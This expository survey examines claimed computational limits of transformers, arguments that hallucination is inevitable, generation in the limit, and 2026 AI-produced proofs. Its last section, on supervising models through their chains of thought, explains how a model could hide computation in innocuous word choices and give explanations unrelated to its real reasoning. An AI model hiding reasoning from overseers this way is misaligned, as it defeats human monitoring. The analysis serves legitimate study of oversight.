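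### Claims that language models cannot do certain tasks

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) and *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) trace hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, to limits on computation. Part of the evidence that Peng and colleagues wanted to explain came from *Faith and Fate* (2023), in which transformers multiplied numbers and solved logic puzzles less accurately as the number of steps grew.

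| Claim | Pass or generation | Input length | Attention and precision | Unproved assumption | Weights or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one layer cannot combine two facts (Peng and colleagues) | one pass | above a size that one can calculate | softmax, any fixed number of bits | none | no weights work |
| no number of layers is enough to evaluate circuits (Peng and colleagues) | one pass | growing | softmax, O(log n) bits | L ≠ P | no weights work |
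| tasks with n³ steps or more lead to false output (Sikka and Sikka) | proof covers one pass, claim covers generation | growing | any | none | no weights work |
| accuracy falls as steps are added (*Faith and Fate*) | generation | lengths tested | those of the models tested | none | trained models only |

### Combining two facts

The first theorem of Peng and colleagues concerns prompts that list the mother of each of n people and the profession of each of n women, then ask for the profession of John's mother. At the position of "John", each attention head sums weighted values from all the sentences about professions. If the layer has H heads of dimension d and uses p bits per number, all the information about professions that reaches this position fits into H(d + 1)p bits. An arbitrary table of n professions takes n log₂ n bits to describe. If that exceeds H(d + 1)p, two different tables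 produce the same numbers, and the layer gives the same answer for both. The layer cannot select only the profession of John's mother, because it has to find the mother and the profession at the same time.

The bound applies at realistic sizes. A layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers receives at most 66,048 bits, so it must fail on some tables once n exceeds about 5,340. For random tables with n = 10,000, it is wrong at least 17% of the time.

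However, the theorem covers only one layer. With two layers, the first can find the mother and the second her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not hold for several layers, and they point out that the same proof shows a single layer cannot do a simpler task. If a prompt lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", a single layer cannot give the answer at the last token, because that token's query does not depend on the name. Language models have dozens of layers and routinely answer such questions. Chen and colleagues' later bound covers several layers, but only for enormously long inputs.

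A second theorem shows that a single layer generating a chain of thought needs at least on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) steps to apply one function many times. The proof sets the number of applications to a hundredth of this quantity and shows that the layer needs about one step for each. Writing down every intermediate result also takes about that many steps, so the theorem rules out much shorter chains of thought but does not show that the task is impossible. For the layer above, the function would need a table of about 66 billion entries before the bound required even ten steps.

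Peng and colleagues show that a machine with logarithmic memory can carry out a single pass of a network with any fixed number of layers, by recomputing earlier vectors whenever it needs them. A single pass therefore cannot evaluate arbitrary circuits unless L = P. It also cannot decide whether a directed graph has a path from one given point to another unless L = NL, where NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with logarithmic memory if it can also guess.

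This is a sound conditional result, but it does not explain the multiplication errors in *Faith and Fate*. Peng and colleagues treat multiplication as a case of circuit evaluation, and a special case can be much easier than the general problem. TC0 circuits can multiply, so the bounds on a single pass do not rule out multiplication. Another task in *Faith and Fate* was to find the largest sum of numbers from a list, no two of which are adjacent. This requires only two running totals, which fit in logarithmic memory if the numbers are small. The failures may therefore have come from training, or from models too small for the task. Peng and colleagues call such complexity results "mere warnings".

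Language models may also succeed with a chain of thought where they fail without one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, spelled out the word letter by letter and reliably answered 1.

### A fixed amount of work for each symbol

Sikka and Sikka start from the fact that a network performs the same number of operations on every input of a given length. They measured about 109 billion arithmetic operations for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on any 17-token prompt. For a prompt of N tokens and vectors of dimension d, the number of operations grows in proportion to N²·d. They conclude that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" if the task takes n³ steps or more, where n is some number smaller than N.

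The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, by which some yes-or-no problems on inputs of length N can be solved in N³ steps but not in roughly N². No fixed network that answers after one pass can solve such a problem at every length. This holds for every kind of attention and training, without any unproved assumption. It also holds if the network writes a fixed number of symbols before answering, because that multiplies the work only by a constant.

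The argument fails for longer chains, because every generated token adds operations. At 109 billion operations for 17 tokens, a chain of a million tokens takes at least 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing every string of length k. A generator can do this in easy steps, writing one string after another. They also ask how many such strings there are, but a formula gives the number without a list. With two symbols and k = 20, it is 2²⁰.

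Their example of multiplying two n × n matrices has a different problem. The usual method takes n³ steps, but the prompt has to contain 2n² numbers. For n = 100, N is at least 20,000, so N² is at least 400 million, while n³ is only 1 million. A single pass does more than enough operations. In the 1960s, Strassen also found a faster method.

Sikka and Sikka also argue that one model cannot check another's work, because checking can be harder than solving. Their example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. But the checker does not have to try every route, since a standard method that stores the best partial routes takes about 400 million steps. Every known method of exact verification still takes exponential time in the worst case, but that limits all computers, not just language models.

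Sikka and Sikka doubt that written reasoning helps, for two reasons. The first is that each step has the same limited complexity as before, but the theorems about chains of thought show that many such steps can together solve any problem in P. The second, that models may not be allowed enough tokens, is a real limit. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that must write out each move cannot finish with a budget of 100,000 tokens. It could, however, write a short program that prints the moves. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model.

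### From Turing completeness to "can do anything"

The Turing completeness theorems show that, for each program, there are weights with which a transformer can run it, provided that some resource such as precision or the context window can grow. They do not show that training will find those weights, and Qiao and colleagues give conditions under which it almost certainly does not. Turing completeness therefore does not imply that language models can solve any problem.

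A network with ideal weights can do no more than a computer program. No program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop, so no Turing-complete network can either. If a problem takes exponential time on a computer, a network that simulates the computer won't solve it any faster. Turing completeness is also common. A machine with two counters and a few simple instructions has it, given enough time and a suitable program. Problems usually remain unsolved because nobody knows a program that solves them.

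### What the proofs of 2026 refute

By late 2026, systems that generate long chains of reasoning had solved major open problems. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 372 problems at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a method for multiplying n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026, *On mass-produced math*) estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. In November, Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and produced 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to Aaronson (2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

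These results show that limits on one layer or one pass do not imply limits on everything a language model can generate. They also show that models can produce reliable work on tasks too hard for a single pass. The proof assistant Lean checks each step of a proof separately, so verifying a finished proof is far easier than finding it.

The systems did not find these proofs in a single pass, so their success is compatible with the TC0 bound. It is also compatible with worst-case hardness, because the hardness theorems concern infinitely many inputs of growing length, whereas each open problem is a single input, for which a trivial network can output the right answer.

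One of the new results, a language model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, adds to the known limits. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no language model can do so on every input with a chain of thought of polynomial length. Another result, L = BPL, shows that randomness does not expand the set of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. It leaves open whether L = NL, so the conditional theorem of Peng and colleagues is unaffected.

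Other conditional limits no longer have a proof, because they depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's models refuted in October.

Language models solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, a success rate below 10%, as Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More*. These successes therefore do not show that language models can do everything either.

### Whether false output is inevitable

Some arguments that hallucination is inevitable do not involve circuits. A simple one is that softmax gives every string a positive probability, so a model that uses it must sometimes produce false strings, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) observes. The probability of producing one can be negligibly small, however.

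Another argument uses diagonalisation. Suppose we list all possible models and define the correct answer to question i as something other than model i's output. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies that the practical implications of such theorems need careful interpretation, because the questions a model gets wrong may almost never come up.

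Kalai and colleagues give an argument about how often errors occur. They consider a finite set of plausible strings, some valid and some false, and a base model, meaning one that has only learned to imitate its training text. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of false strings. The test strings are half valid training text and half false strings drawn uniformly at random. If V is the number of valid strings, then

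error rate of generation ≥ 2 × (error rate of classification) − V/E − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often training text falls above the threshold and how often the model's output does.

The classifier can err by accepting a false string or rejecting a valid one. Each false string it accepts has a probability above 1/E under the model, so the share of false strings it accepts is at most the model's probability of generating an accepted false string. The share of valid text it rejects differs by δ from the model's probability of generating a rejected string. Valid strings contribute at most V/E to that probability, because there are at most V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. False strings contribute the rest. Adding the two shares gives the bound.

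For example, a base model with no information about someone's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. Every date then falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong half the time. With δ = 0, the bound gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate depends on what fraction of them appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a correction that shrinks as the training set grows, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

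The theorem seems to turn limits on recognisers into limits on generators. If no model of a certain type can classify strings well, all calibrated models of that type must generate errors. This does hold for a model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "was completely out of", it cannot use the first word of the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it is wrong at least half the time.

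The classifier in the theorem uses the probability of a finished string, which is the product of the probabilities predicted at each step. A generator for (ab)\* gives every string outside the language probability zero, so checking whether this product is zero classifies strings perfectly, even when no single pass of the same network can. Theorems about the limits of single-pass recognisers therefore do not affect this bound.

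Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and output "I don't know" for the rest. It would make no errors but would imitate its training text poorly. Training after the base model stage can move a model away from calibration, though most tests discourage this by giving no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 9 points and a reward of 1, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

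### Generating from a language without identifying it

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that a learner can eventually generate only valid strings even if it never finds out which language they come from. An adversary secretly picks a language from a countable list of infinite languages and presents its strings one by one, in any order, so that each one eventually appears. After each string, the learner must output one that has not yet appeared. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the language. The paper proves that one algorithm succeeds for every such list. Gold showed in 1967 that *identifying* the language in this setting is impossible even for some simple families of languages.

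Sequences of equally spaced whole numbers illustrate the difference. Some have a first number and continue upwards for ever, and others are infinite in both directions. Suppose the adversary presents 0, −1, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "all whole numbers from −1 upwards", since that may be the true language. The adversary then presents −2 and continues upwards until the learner changes its guess to "from −2 upwards". If the adversary goes on to do the same with −3, −4 and so on for ever, the true language is all whole numbers, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

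Generating is easy, however. If the learner has seen 3 and 15, it can output 27, because the spacing must divide 12 and every sequence continues upwards. In general, it can add the difference between any two numbers it has seen to the largest. This learner never makes a mistake after the second number, but it leaves out everything below the numbers it has seen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm has a similar weakness, since it may generate from an ever narrower part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this trade-off between avoiding false output and keeping variety.

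The theorem shows that seeing only examples and never learning the rules does not by itself make false output unavoidable. It does not cover transformers, running time or uncountable collections, and for infinite lists it sets no limit on how many examples the learner needs. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that allowing a higher rate of errors makes more collections learnable. It also shows that for some collections an adversary can keep any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

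Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, ask when such learning is efficient. In their version, the strings have a fixed length, the examples are random members of the language, and the learner must produce a program that samples almost uniformly from the whole language. If the allowed distance from uniform is 0.01, at most 1% of the output can be invalid, and the program cannot leave out much of the language.

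Without a time limit, the number of examples needed for learning grows with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex the family of candidate languages is. How hard learning is under a time limit depends on the family. For example, if one-way functions exist, there is a family for which learning to sample takes polynomial time but learning to classify strings one at a time with few mistakes is hard.

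For another family of languages, an algorithm can quickly find a candidate that fits any set of labelled examples, or sample from any *known* language in the family. But no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to sample from an unknown one, assuming a certain kind of digital signature is secure. The assumption is plausible because seeing many signed messages should not let anyone forge new ones.

These learners output programs that turn random bits into strings. Such a program can be fast even if no fast left-to-right generator exists, as with strings that consist of a number followed by its factors. Kalavasis and colleagues' positive results therefore do not automatically apply to language models.

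### Whether hard reasoning must appear in the text

Developers can try to supervise language models by reading their chains of thought. The bounds on a single pass seem to support this approach. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, the model has to write out intermediate results, where a reader could see them.

The theorems support part of this argument. A fixed network with O(log n) bits of precision cannot solve problems outside TC0 by generating a number of symbols proportional to log n, at least with fixed-point numbers. So to solve such a problem on long enough inputs, a model that feeds back only its generated symbols must generate more than that. Looped networks and other forms of latent thought avoid this requirement by passing vectors between steps.

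The theorems do not guarantee that anyone can understand the text, because they concern the number of symbols and not their meaning to a reader. To compute PARITY, a network needs to pass on one bit per step. It could write "big" for an even count and "large" for an odd one in an otherwise ordinary description of a house. Even a readable explanation may not match the computation behind the answer. If a problem is easy enough for a single pass, the network can find the answer without the text and write anything.

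The theorems also don't give a practical input length beyond which a model must write out intermediate steps. If TC0 differs from NC1, a transformer cannot track shuffles of five objects at every length in a single pass. But combining shuffles in pairs reduces a million of them to one in 20 rounds, so a network with a few dozen layers could in principle track them all in one pass, given enough precision. Sixty rounds would be enough for about 10¹⁸ shuffles, far more than a model would read in practice.

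Even when a model writes a long chain of thought, outsiders may not see it. OpenAI published what it called reasoning traces for ten of its October results, but Leech and colleagues describe them as compressed summaries of the model's attempts. In recent measurements, frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning.
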